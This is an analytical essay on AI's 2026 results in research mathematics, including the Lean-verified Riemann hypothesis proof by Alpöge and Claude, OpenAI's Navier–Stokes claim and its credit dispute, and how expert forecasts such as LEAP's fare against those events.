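*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June the best AI scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of research problems that the models hadn't seen before. AI had solved the unit distance problem a month earlier, so a model can solve a famous problem that no human expert had solved and still fail many questions that specialists can answer.

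### Counterexamples, combinations and new theory

A result can provide a counterexample, which others can examine directly. It can combine known methods, often from distant subjects. It can also introduce new theory, which gives mathematicians concepts or tools they didn't have before and is often valuable mainly because it helps solve other problems. A single result can do more than one of these.

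| Result | Kind of contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample | A formula with no known explanation |
| Curves of rank 30 and 31 | Record examples | They don't settle whether ranks are unbounded |
| Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample from combined methods | Existing number theory applied to geometry |
| Schmitt's problem | Combination | Techniques from another part of algebraic geometry |
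| Erdős problem 728 | Known methods | Similar results had similar proofs |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Proof, kind not yet clear | Depends on how new the methods are |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Claimed disproof | Review under way in late October |

Translating an existing proof into Lean belongs in none of these categories. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a 13-million-line version of the proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance. Anthropic had expected the job to take years. This was a remarkable feat of checking, but it did not solve an open problem, because Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995.

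None of the results in the table is a clear case of new theory. A clear case would resemble Guth and Katz's work, whose tools went on to solve many other problems in combinatorial geometry. Bloom had hoped that a solution to the unit distance problem would also bring new geometric tools, and thought some of his colleagues would be disappointed. But the line between combining methods and building theory isn't sharp. The Decoder reports that within a week people had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture. By July Tao had written his own account of the constructions, and *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites it. If mathematicians keep finding uses for the technique, the counterexample will look more like the start of a theory than it did in May.

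These differences matter for judging forecasts. A forecast that AI would settle a famous conjecture by mid-2026 was correct, but a forecast that it would not yet be building new theory could also have been correct, at least until the autumn. Litt points out that many people in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes rather than single problems. In May he thought that AI had barely affected them, but he expected that to change. Gowers, despite his relief, guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

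## Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered one million dollars for each. AI has played a large part in claimed solutions to two of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude has passed every computer check so far, and I think it is fair to call that problem solved. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is supported by less public evidence and leaves the more natural form of the question open. The institute has not paid a prize for either, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

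### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers rely on them to forecast weather and design aircraft. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid, ignoring the fact that it consists of separate molecules:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, and the left-hand side is the fluid's acceleration. The terms on the right stand for pressure, internal friction (with strength ν) and any outside force f, such as the push of a stirring spoon. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed.

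Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, nobody after him could show whether it stays smooth forever. Fluid motion gathers energy into smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out again. If friction spreads it too slowly, the equations give an infinite speed somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing it.

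Charles Fefferman wrote the institute's official description of the problem. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one would qualify for the prize.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What the proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | A box with opposite faces joined | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite space | Allowed, if smooth | Some flow breaks down |
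| D | A box with opposite faces joined | Allowed, if smooth | Some flow breaks down |

For C and D, the prize requires an outside force f that stays smooth throughout. You could pick any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and work out what f would have to be, but that f normally becomes infinite along with the flow. A successful proof needs a flow whose infinite terms cancel, so that f stays smooth.

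### Who has claimed which version?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents, working together for 88 hours, had found a blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations with a smooth force. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, OpenAI told Alpöge that the result covered both statements C and D. Proving either one would satisfy the terms of the prize, but it would still be unknown whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

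The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released rough drafts of three papers, about 245 pages in all, that he had written with Alpöge. Their results include blow-ups with smooth forces for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids in which warmer parts rise. The pair had these results by 15 August and checked them in Lean on 22 August. They used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster paid for the computing himself. OpenAI's result goes further because it covers the full Navier–Stokes equations, in which friction smooths out the swirls.

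In November, Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge also claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. It would disprove A or B, depending on where the fluid is, and would also prove C or D, because a force of zero is smooth.

Lean has checked the Euler and Boussinesq results, but neither solves a prize problem. Tom's Hardware described OpenAI's result as a claim, while Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* treated the problem as solved. Ten weeks later, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem. Quanta presented the unforced result as a claim too. I would treat both as claimed solutions until specialists or independent proof checkers confirm them.

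### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster says he contacted a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that rumours of Anthropic solving a major problem probably referred to his own work with Alpöge, a private collaboration that involved neither man's employer. On 6 September he spoke to that mathematician and to Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, and learned that OpenAI had a proof. He says it took the same broad approach as his, which almost nobody else was pursuing.

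He also says Bubeck offered to let him write the paper announcing OpenAI's result if it credited the company's model and did not list Alpöge as an author, because Alpöge worked for a competitor. In the version given by Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, Bubeck asked Buckmaster why he would want to ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms.

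The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI's model benefited from the pair's Codex sessions. Clubic points out that OpenAI trains on individual customers' Codex sessions unless they opt out, and that when TechCrunch asked Bubeck whether the pair's sessions had helped, he didn't say. That leaves the question open, but it isn't evidence of copying. Buckmaster says his approach built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which OpenAI's model could have found on its own.

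Better evidence supports the charge that OpenAI raced to finish a problem after hearing that others were close. Understanding AI reports that the company began its work after hearing the rumours, and argues that if everyone behaved this way, mathematicians would have to keep promising results secret. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields Medalists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

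The rumours also affect how impressive the result is. Gowers proposed measuring a proof by the hints an expert would need. He meant mathematical hints, but news that a famous problem is within reach is also a hint, because it gives people a reason to pay for a large search. The 88 hours therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents could have picked out this problem as ready to solve without news of other people's progress.

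### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, at a rate mathematicians can predict well. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For a trillion, that square root is a million.

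Each zero of the zeta function in the strip between real parts 0 and 1 adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x. A zero with real part σ adds a wave that grows roughly like x^σ. If every zero in the strip has real part ½, as Riemann proposed in 1859, no wave grows much faster than √x. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually make the primes far more irregular.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over primes in regular sequences, such as the primes ending in 7. It doesn't cover the much wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the hypothesis to hold. The generalised version matters because number theorists have spent decades proving theorems that depend on it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains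 that a correct proof immediately confirms those theorems.

### Six weeks with Claude

Claude had failed at the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, a few months earlier. In August, Anthropic reported that a request about the hypothesis had led Claude to a new result on the zeta function, but not to a proof. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it was a week before.

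Alpöge was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who examined that result. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he began his own attempt in earnest on 6 October, turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, and made the crucial advance on 15 November by combining several methods. He and Claude reached the generalised version the next day. He released the Lean files on 20 November, in the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" but denied having a cynical reason for it.

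The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. The aim there is to show that the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system is close to its expected value. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians call the number of repeats the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

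You can check that a point is a zero of a polynomial ten times over by checking that the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link stands in for one more repetition of the zero. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million.

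Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises one of its central ideas as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In a simple version, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. Divisibility by a high power of a prime is the whole-number counterpart of a high multiplicity, so this idea resembles Stepanov's. In Rubinstein's account, the conflict eventually produces the exponent ½.

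### How did people check the proof?

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged the proof by four criteria from a blog post dated 12 November, eight days before the release, so nobody had chosen the criteria to suit the proof.

The people checking the proof first had to confirm that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined that statement. Next, dozens of people compiled the files on their own computers, which makes Lean check each step and stop at any that doesn't follow. There were no errors, and everyone got the same exported proof.

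The checkers then had to make sure that the files proved the right theorem. In April 2025, a visitor to the Lean community chat posted a supposed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that failed this test. David Loeffler, who had reported Mathlib's formal statement with Stoll, replied that its final line only stated a claim without proving it. The claim also wasn't the Riemann hypothesis. For Alpöge's proof, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and the two comparison tools matched his theorem to it.

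The fourth criterion was that the proof be valid. Lean's own kernel accepted the exported proof, as did several independent checkers, including nanoda and con-leche. Another, lean4lean, stopped on five of the files when it reached a limit on computing steps, then accepted them once the limit was raised. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept an invalid argument, assuming ordinary set theory. This answers the worry that Lean's own logic might have a flaw. The exported proof contained no executable code, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered with the checks.

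Andrew Sutherland of MIT also searched for hidden assumptions and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful check on Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, because a subtly wrong version would probably not imply them.

On 21 November, one day after the release, the communities certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate. Hindustan Times had expected the process to take weeks.

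One vocal critic, who says she is a physics graduate student, said on the first day that she had found a potentially fatal flaw, and repeated after the certification that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the experts think the proof has held up. A successful objection would have to show either that Mathlib's definition is wrong or that several separately written checkers share the same error. An error in the definition would be easy to demonstrate because the definition is short and public.

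The press also reported a rival proof by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo. Landymore (2026) says in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo had worked on it for more than a decade and felt forced to release it early because of Alpöge's announcement. It runs to 940 pages, and thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready and has many problems. Both proofs could be correct, since they aim at the same theorem. An error in Masullo's would not affect Alpöge's, and if Masullo's turned out to be right, mathematicians would have a second proof, written by a person.

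### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter Lean proofs of the same five theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines, less than half a percent of the original. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day without finding an error, and that Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

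The original length was therefore a poor guide to the argument's depth. Alpöge admitted on 23 November that he had let the Lean code grow because he found big numbers funny, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. He added that the 250,000 pages he had claimed for a written version, a figure several newspapers had already repeated, was also a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but nobody else has seen that text, so the size of the Lean files is the only length worth quoting.

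Even a shorter computer proof doesn't explain the argument to a human reader. Rubinstein's written account, produced with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but several intermediate results still lacked a proof that people could follow. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, were written with AI doing much of the work. By about the start of December, no independent person had reviewed either in full.

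On 2 December, Holtz (2026) took a different route in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, giving a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single estimate about inert primes. These are primes that stay prime in a chosen larger number system, as 3 and 7 do in the Gaussian integers. A zero to the right of the line would change a certain average over these primes in a way that the estimate rules out. The paper makes clear where the difficulty lies but doesn't prove the hardest part of the estimate, so readers still need the Lean proof to know that the hypothesis is true.

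On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems. Its Lean code compiles, but it takes three outside theorems as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems, so the extension is less certain than Alpöge's result.

### Does anybody understand it?

No one yet claims to understand the whole proof. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, told reporters he was "super excited" that the problem had a solution but said that no human fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he does not fully understand it either. He lacks expertise in some of the mathematics Claude used, and he warned that his description of those parts, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".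 Filippo Nuccio, a French number theorist, wrote that the proof seemed to contain all the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that few people could follow all of it even in a well-written paper.

This limits what mathematicians can do with the theorem, though it doesn't make the theorem less certain. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, compared a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone that would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. People need the ideas as well as the certificate to use a proof that way. The Clay Institute hasn't decided what to do about the prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules came from "a pre-AI era".

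### How much of the work was Claude's?

Alpöge says he chose the direction. He found a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered the research towards a similar situation for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, developed the technical parts and suggested the length of the chain.

Others divide the credit differently. Quanta stresses that Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many rounds of work. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge in a joint certificate that does not mention Claude. Singal observes that Alpöge gave the AI more of the credit than he gave himself.

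Alpöge's account is the main evidence. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it. But he had dreamed of solving this problem since his student days, and few mathematicians would lightly give away credit for that. His admission that he doesn't understand parts of the proof is particularly believable, because it is embarrassing and other experts could easily test it by asking him questions.

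Earlier results that year suggest that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude did not prove the hypothesis in August, and in October OpenAI's model, with simple prompts, proved only the much weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude succeeded within the next six weeks. The comparison is imperfect because he used an internal version of Claude that may have been better than the one in August, and he had seen OpenAI's result. A fairer test would give the version of Claude he used the problem without internet access or his ideas, and count how often it found a proof.

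## How do the forecasts about research mathematics stand?

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how soon AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived more than a year before that deadline, yet the official answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. Several other forecasts about research mathematics are in a similar position because their terms require more than a correct proof, such as a journal publication or an AI that worked alone.

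### The Millennium question

The institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the experts' probabilities for three deadlines, each on 31 December.

| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65.4% or more |
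| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% or more |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for *Wave 2* (2025), and the groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the median was 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts. In the XPT three years earlier, superforecasters had given olympiad gold only about a quarter of the probability that experts gave it.

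The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers. Mathematicians had no category of their own, but at least one took part. That mathematician wrote that AI at the time could apply known techniques and get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Eight months later, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined known techniques, but top mathematicians had tried that problem and failed to solve it.

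Respondents with high forecasts often cited the olympiad medals and progress on FrontierMath. Those with low forecasts replied that gifted students solve olympiad problems in an afternoon using known methods, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Many also thought that language models only match patterns and that a solution would need a different kind of AI. Claude is a language model, so the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that view, although Alpöge chose the direction of the work.

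Two experts' arguments have held up very differently. One doubted that companies had much economic reason to build AI for such hard problems, but OpenAI later paid for an enormous search on Navier–Stokes. Another considered the Riemann hypothesis especially suitable for AI-supported work and compared it to the four-colour theorem, which people proved by framing the problem and leaving a very large verification to a computer. The Riemann hypothesis was an excellent choice, but the comparison was less accurate because Claude developed much of the argument as well as checking it.

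### What the Clay Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out a long route from a proof to a prize:

1. A "Qualifying Outlet" publishes the solution. This normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published refereeing process.
2. At least two years pass.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution. The institute can judge this from independent articles, conferences and awards.
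4. The institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.
5. The committee reports, and the institute decides whether to award the prize.

The two-year period has probably not started, because Alpöge released Lean code instead of a traditional paper (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its release, the period would end in November 2028, almost eleven months after LEAP's 2027 deadline.

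The institute has some freedom to move faster. It can change its rules at its sole discretion, and it can relax the conditions on journals if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. A Lean certificate confirmed by several independent programs would give those experts unusually good grounds for such advice. The rules date from September 2018 and were not written with this situation in mind.

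General acceptance may also come more easily than for an ordinary paper of this size. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him too. But he still has to work to understand the proof.

### What LEAP requires

LEAP's question requires "credible reports by CMI [the Clay Mathematics Institute] that a solution has been found", either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. It doesn't mention a prize. If the institute announced next spring that AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, the 2027 question could resolve as yes before any prize was awarded.

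That is unlikely, because the rules also commit the institute to refusing any request to recognise a proposed solution. Bridson, its president, has called Alpöge's release "an announcement of historic significance", but said the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult". These remarks do not amount to a report that a solution exists. In June 2025, a few months before the survey, Bridson had said that AI was very far from being able to say "anything serious" about any of the problems, and one LEAP expert cited this as a reason for a low forecast.

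The difference between a solution and a prize could also matter for Navier–Stokes. The institute may withhold a prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit, which OpenAI and Buckmaster dispute. It might then accept the solution without awarding the prize, which would satisfy LEAP's wording.

LEAP has a separate test for substantial assistance. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field of the solved problem judge whether the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI", and at least three must agree that it is.

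The Riemann proof should pass the test. Nobody doubts that it is important, and Alpöge says that Claude developed parts he doesn't understand, so he could hardly have produced them alone. A sceptical panellist could still argue that other people would have found the proof eventually, because the test sets no time limit. Originality may be even harder to judge while no one fully understands the argument.

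### Dan Mayland's 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The 2% came almost entirely from the Clay rules. Mayland took "solved" to mean that a solution had been published, had waited two years and had been generally accepted, as the institute requires. For the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, a solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed, and the institute would have had to decide very quickly. He also noted that the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which it has awarded the prize.

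For the later dates, Mayland considered how long the problems had gone unsolved. He put their average age at about 100 years, which gives one solution in roughly 700 problem-years across the seven problems. He rejected a rate of one solution every 25 years, the time since the institute announced the prizes, because most of the problems are much older than the prizes.

The choice of rate makes a large difference. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of another by the end of 2030 is 19%, which is close to the LEAP median even without adding anything for AI. At Mayland's slower rate, the chance that one of the six remaining problems is solved is only about 4% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. Most of his 40% and 80% forecasts must therefore have come from his beliefs about AI.

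Mayland's main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes and described a team of 20 people who had worked on it for three years. Mayland considered whether the statement was hype from an executive or a serious report from someone who could see the work.

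Hassabis's deadline fell in about July 2026. Later that summer, The Decoder still described the six problems as just as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Hassabis had named the right problem and roughly the right date, but a competitor announced the result. Mayland was right to take him seriously, since anyone who dismissed his statement as marketing would have been much more surprised by the September announcement.

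Mayland based the 80% for 2040 on his broader view that very powerful AI would probably exist by then. If he was wrong, he thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, partly because problems that are extremely hard for people may be easier for a machine with enormous computing power.

### Scoring LEAP on the terms and on the event

The middle column of the table shows the forecasts' scores if the 2027 question resolves as no. The last two columns show their scores based only on whether AI had solved or substantially helped to solve a Millennium problem by the deadline, with the Riemann proof counted as a yes.

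| Forecast | Probability | Brier score on the terms | Brier score on the event | Logarithmic score on the event (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| Mayland, 2027 | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 5.64 |
| Experts, 2030 | 20% | Open | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 20.5% | Open | 0.63 | 2.29 |
| Mayland, 2030 | 40% | Open | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Experts, 2040 | 60% | Open | 0.16 | 0.74 |
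| Mayland, 2040 | 80% | Open | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Mayland's 2% is the best forecast in the table under the question's resolution terms, even though it is the furthest off about the event itself. He was pleased to find the two-year rule because it would improve his Brier score, but his score will be only about 0.01 better than the median expert's.

Scoring his 2% against the event is unfair, because it was not his estimate of the chance of a solution. His 2030 forecast is a better guide to what he thought about the mathematics. If he applied the two-year rule to that date as well, a yes by the end of 2030 would need a published solution by the end of 2028. He must then have given such a solution at least a 40% chance, and probably more, since some solutions would not be accepted in time. That is a far more accurate view of the mathematics than his 2% suggests.

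The experts' 10% for 2027 is harder to interpret. Some low forecasters pointed to the same two-year rule and called both 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Anyone who applied that rule should have answered close to zero for 2027, so most of the panel probably either hadn't looked up the rules or thought the question was about the mathematics. Mayland warned that an unclear question can lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", in which case the median isn't a clean estimate of the probability of any one outcome.

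The 2030 result now depends more on journals and the Clay Institute than on AI. On Mayland's reading, for the answer to be yes, a journal must publish the Riemann proof or a Navier–Stokes solution by the end of 2028, or earlier if the institute's committee needs time to report. The written accounts of the Riemann proof are long and still unreviewed, and a delay like the one for the Poincaré conjecture would run well past 2030. Mayland would score 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no, while the median expert would score 0.64 if it is yes and 0.04 if it is no. These scores will not show who understood AI better.

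The event scores are a better guide to that, and they favour people who expected fast progress. But a single proof decided all three deadlines, so they aren't three separate tests.

### FrontierMath

The LEAP experts also predicted the best AI score by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Their median forecast was 75%, compared with 50% among the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. Eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists tried 23 of these problems in a four-and-a-half-hour competition with internet access, and the average team solved 19%.

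Murphy and colleagues say that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark, which they define as a score of at least 90%. Among the public the share was 6%. The 23% counts experts whose own median forecast was a score that high. It is not the chance the panel gave to saturation, since many of the other experts would have given it some chance too.

Some experts extended the recent trend of about five points every couple of months, while others thought the fastest progress was over. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on Tier 4. That score doesn't cover the first three tiers, but they are much easier, so the model should have little trouble with them. The experts' median was therefore almost certainly too low, and AI probably passed it about four years early. In the experts' defense, even a perfect solver would have lost marks on the faulty problems in the original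 benchmark.

### Questions that require an independent AI

LEAP counts substantial help from AI, while Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently to settle a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. When only 14 had answered, the median was December 2033 and the chance before 2030 was 39.3%. With so few forecasters, two or three new ones can easily cause a shift of that size, so it is weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds.

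The Riemann proof doesn't qualify, even after publication, because Alpöge steered the work for six weeks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a better candidate because its agents appear to have done the mathematics, although people chose the problem after hearing that others were close to solving it. If a journal accepts the proof, the outcome will depend on whether an AI is considered less independent when people choose its problem. A strict reader could say it is, but almost no AI result would ever count by that standard.

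Traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance to 2025–2029 and 33% to 2030–2034. The rules require an AI system to produce a "formally accepted proof", and the description doesn't settle whether an AI system produced the Riemann proof, which Alpöge and Claude found together. If it counts, a 31% forecast scores 1.69 bits, where lower is better. That is better than the LEAP median for 2030 and worse than Mayland's 40%.

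### The bet between Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu

In March 2025 the number theorist Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. The two men have described the terms differently.

| Term | Litt's description | Besiroglu's description |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Comparable to the best few papers of 2025 | Comparable to number theory papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 |
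| Cost | Similar to that of human experts | Up to $100,000 of computing per paper |
| Deadline | By 2030 | March 2030 |
| Human help | None | No detailed mathematical guidance |
| Judge | Litt | Litt |

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) gives Litt's description, and the rules of the Manifold market *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) give Besiroglu's. Litt's standard sounds higher, because the *Annals* publishes more than a few papers a year. His version also isn't limited to number theory.

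Litt offered odds of three to one, risking three times what he could win, which makes sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance. Less than a year later, in February 2026, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." The Manifold market put AI's chance at 63% at one point, with 293 traders.

He changed his mind before AI's most famous results. In the initial First Proof test, mathematicians took ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected". A lemma is only a step in a paper, so these results were still far from what Besiroglu needs.

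Two later results come much closer. The unit distance proof met Gowers's standard for the *Annals*, but it fits Besiroglu's description awkwardly because it uses methods from number theory to answer a question in geometry. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is certainly number theory, and OpenAI's model needed only a simple prompt. If the proof is correct and cost less than $100,000 in computing, it seems to meet all of Besiroglu's terms. The bet remains open because it concerns what AI can do in March 2030, and because Litt has to judge the papers.

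Just after the olympiad medals, Litt also asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof arrived 16 months later. He had listed long-term planning and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to good research by AI.

Counting this as a failed forecast would be too harsh, because Litt gave no probability or date and allowed that AI might overcome some or all of the obstacles soon. An event can happen without having been clearly on the horizon. The LEAP experts gave only a 10% chance to any of the six problems by 2027, so few people would have disagreed with him at the time.

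### Forecasts without probabilities

Gowers made a much older prediction. According to The Decoder, in 2000 he expected a golden age in which computers would take over the boring parts of mathematics and leave people free for the deeper ideas. He thought it would end within the next century, when computers became good enough at proving theorems to transform pure research completely. In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University declared that the golden age was beginning. Seven months later Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers had the order of events about right, but his deadline was so distant that the forecast was little help to anyone planning for the 2020s.

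Terence Tao made a more specific prediction in 2023, that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. The Decoder considers the prediction accurate, and "co-author" is a fair description of Claude's part in the Riemann proof. "Reliable" is more doubtful, since OpenAI itself warned about possible errors in its October release. Tao's forecast can't receive a Brier score because he gave no probability, but he did name a date and came close.

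Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that by 2027 AI would match the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the standard is vague there. Murphy and colleagues thought the prediction might imply much earlier dates for the Millennium problems than their experts gave, but they were unsure how to convert it into dates. Judging by mathematics alone, Anthropic's optimism now looks better founded than the experts' 10% estimate.

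The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* took the olympiad gold as a sign that AI better than any mathematician was within reach without enormous expense. The writer thought progress might slow temporarily, because AI can't surpass people by learning only from problems that people have already solved. But the writer wouldn't bet on a slowdown, and results in 2026 gave no sign of one.

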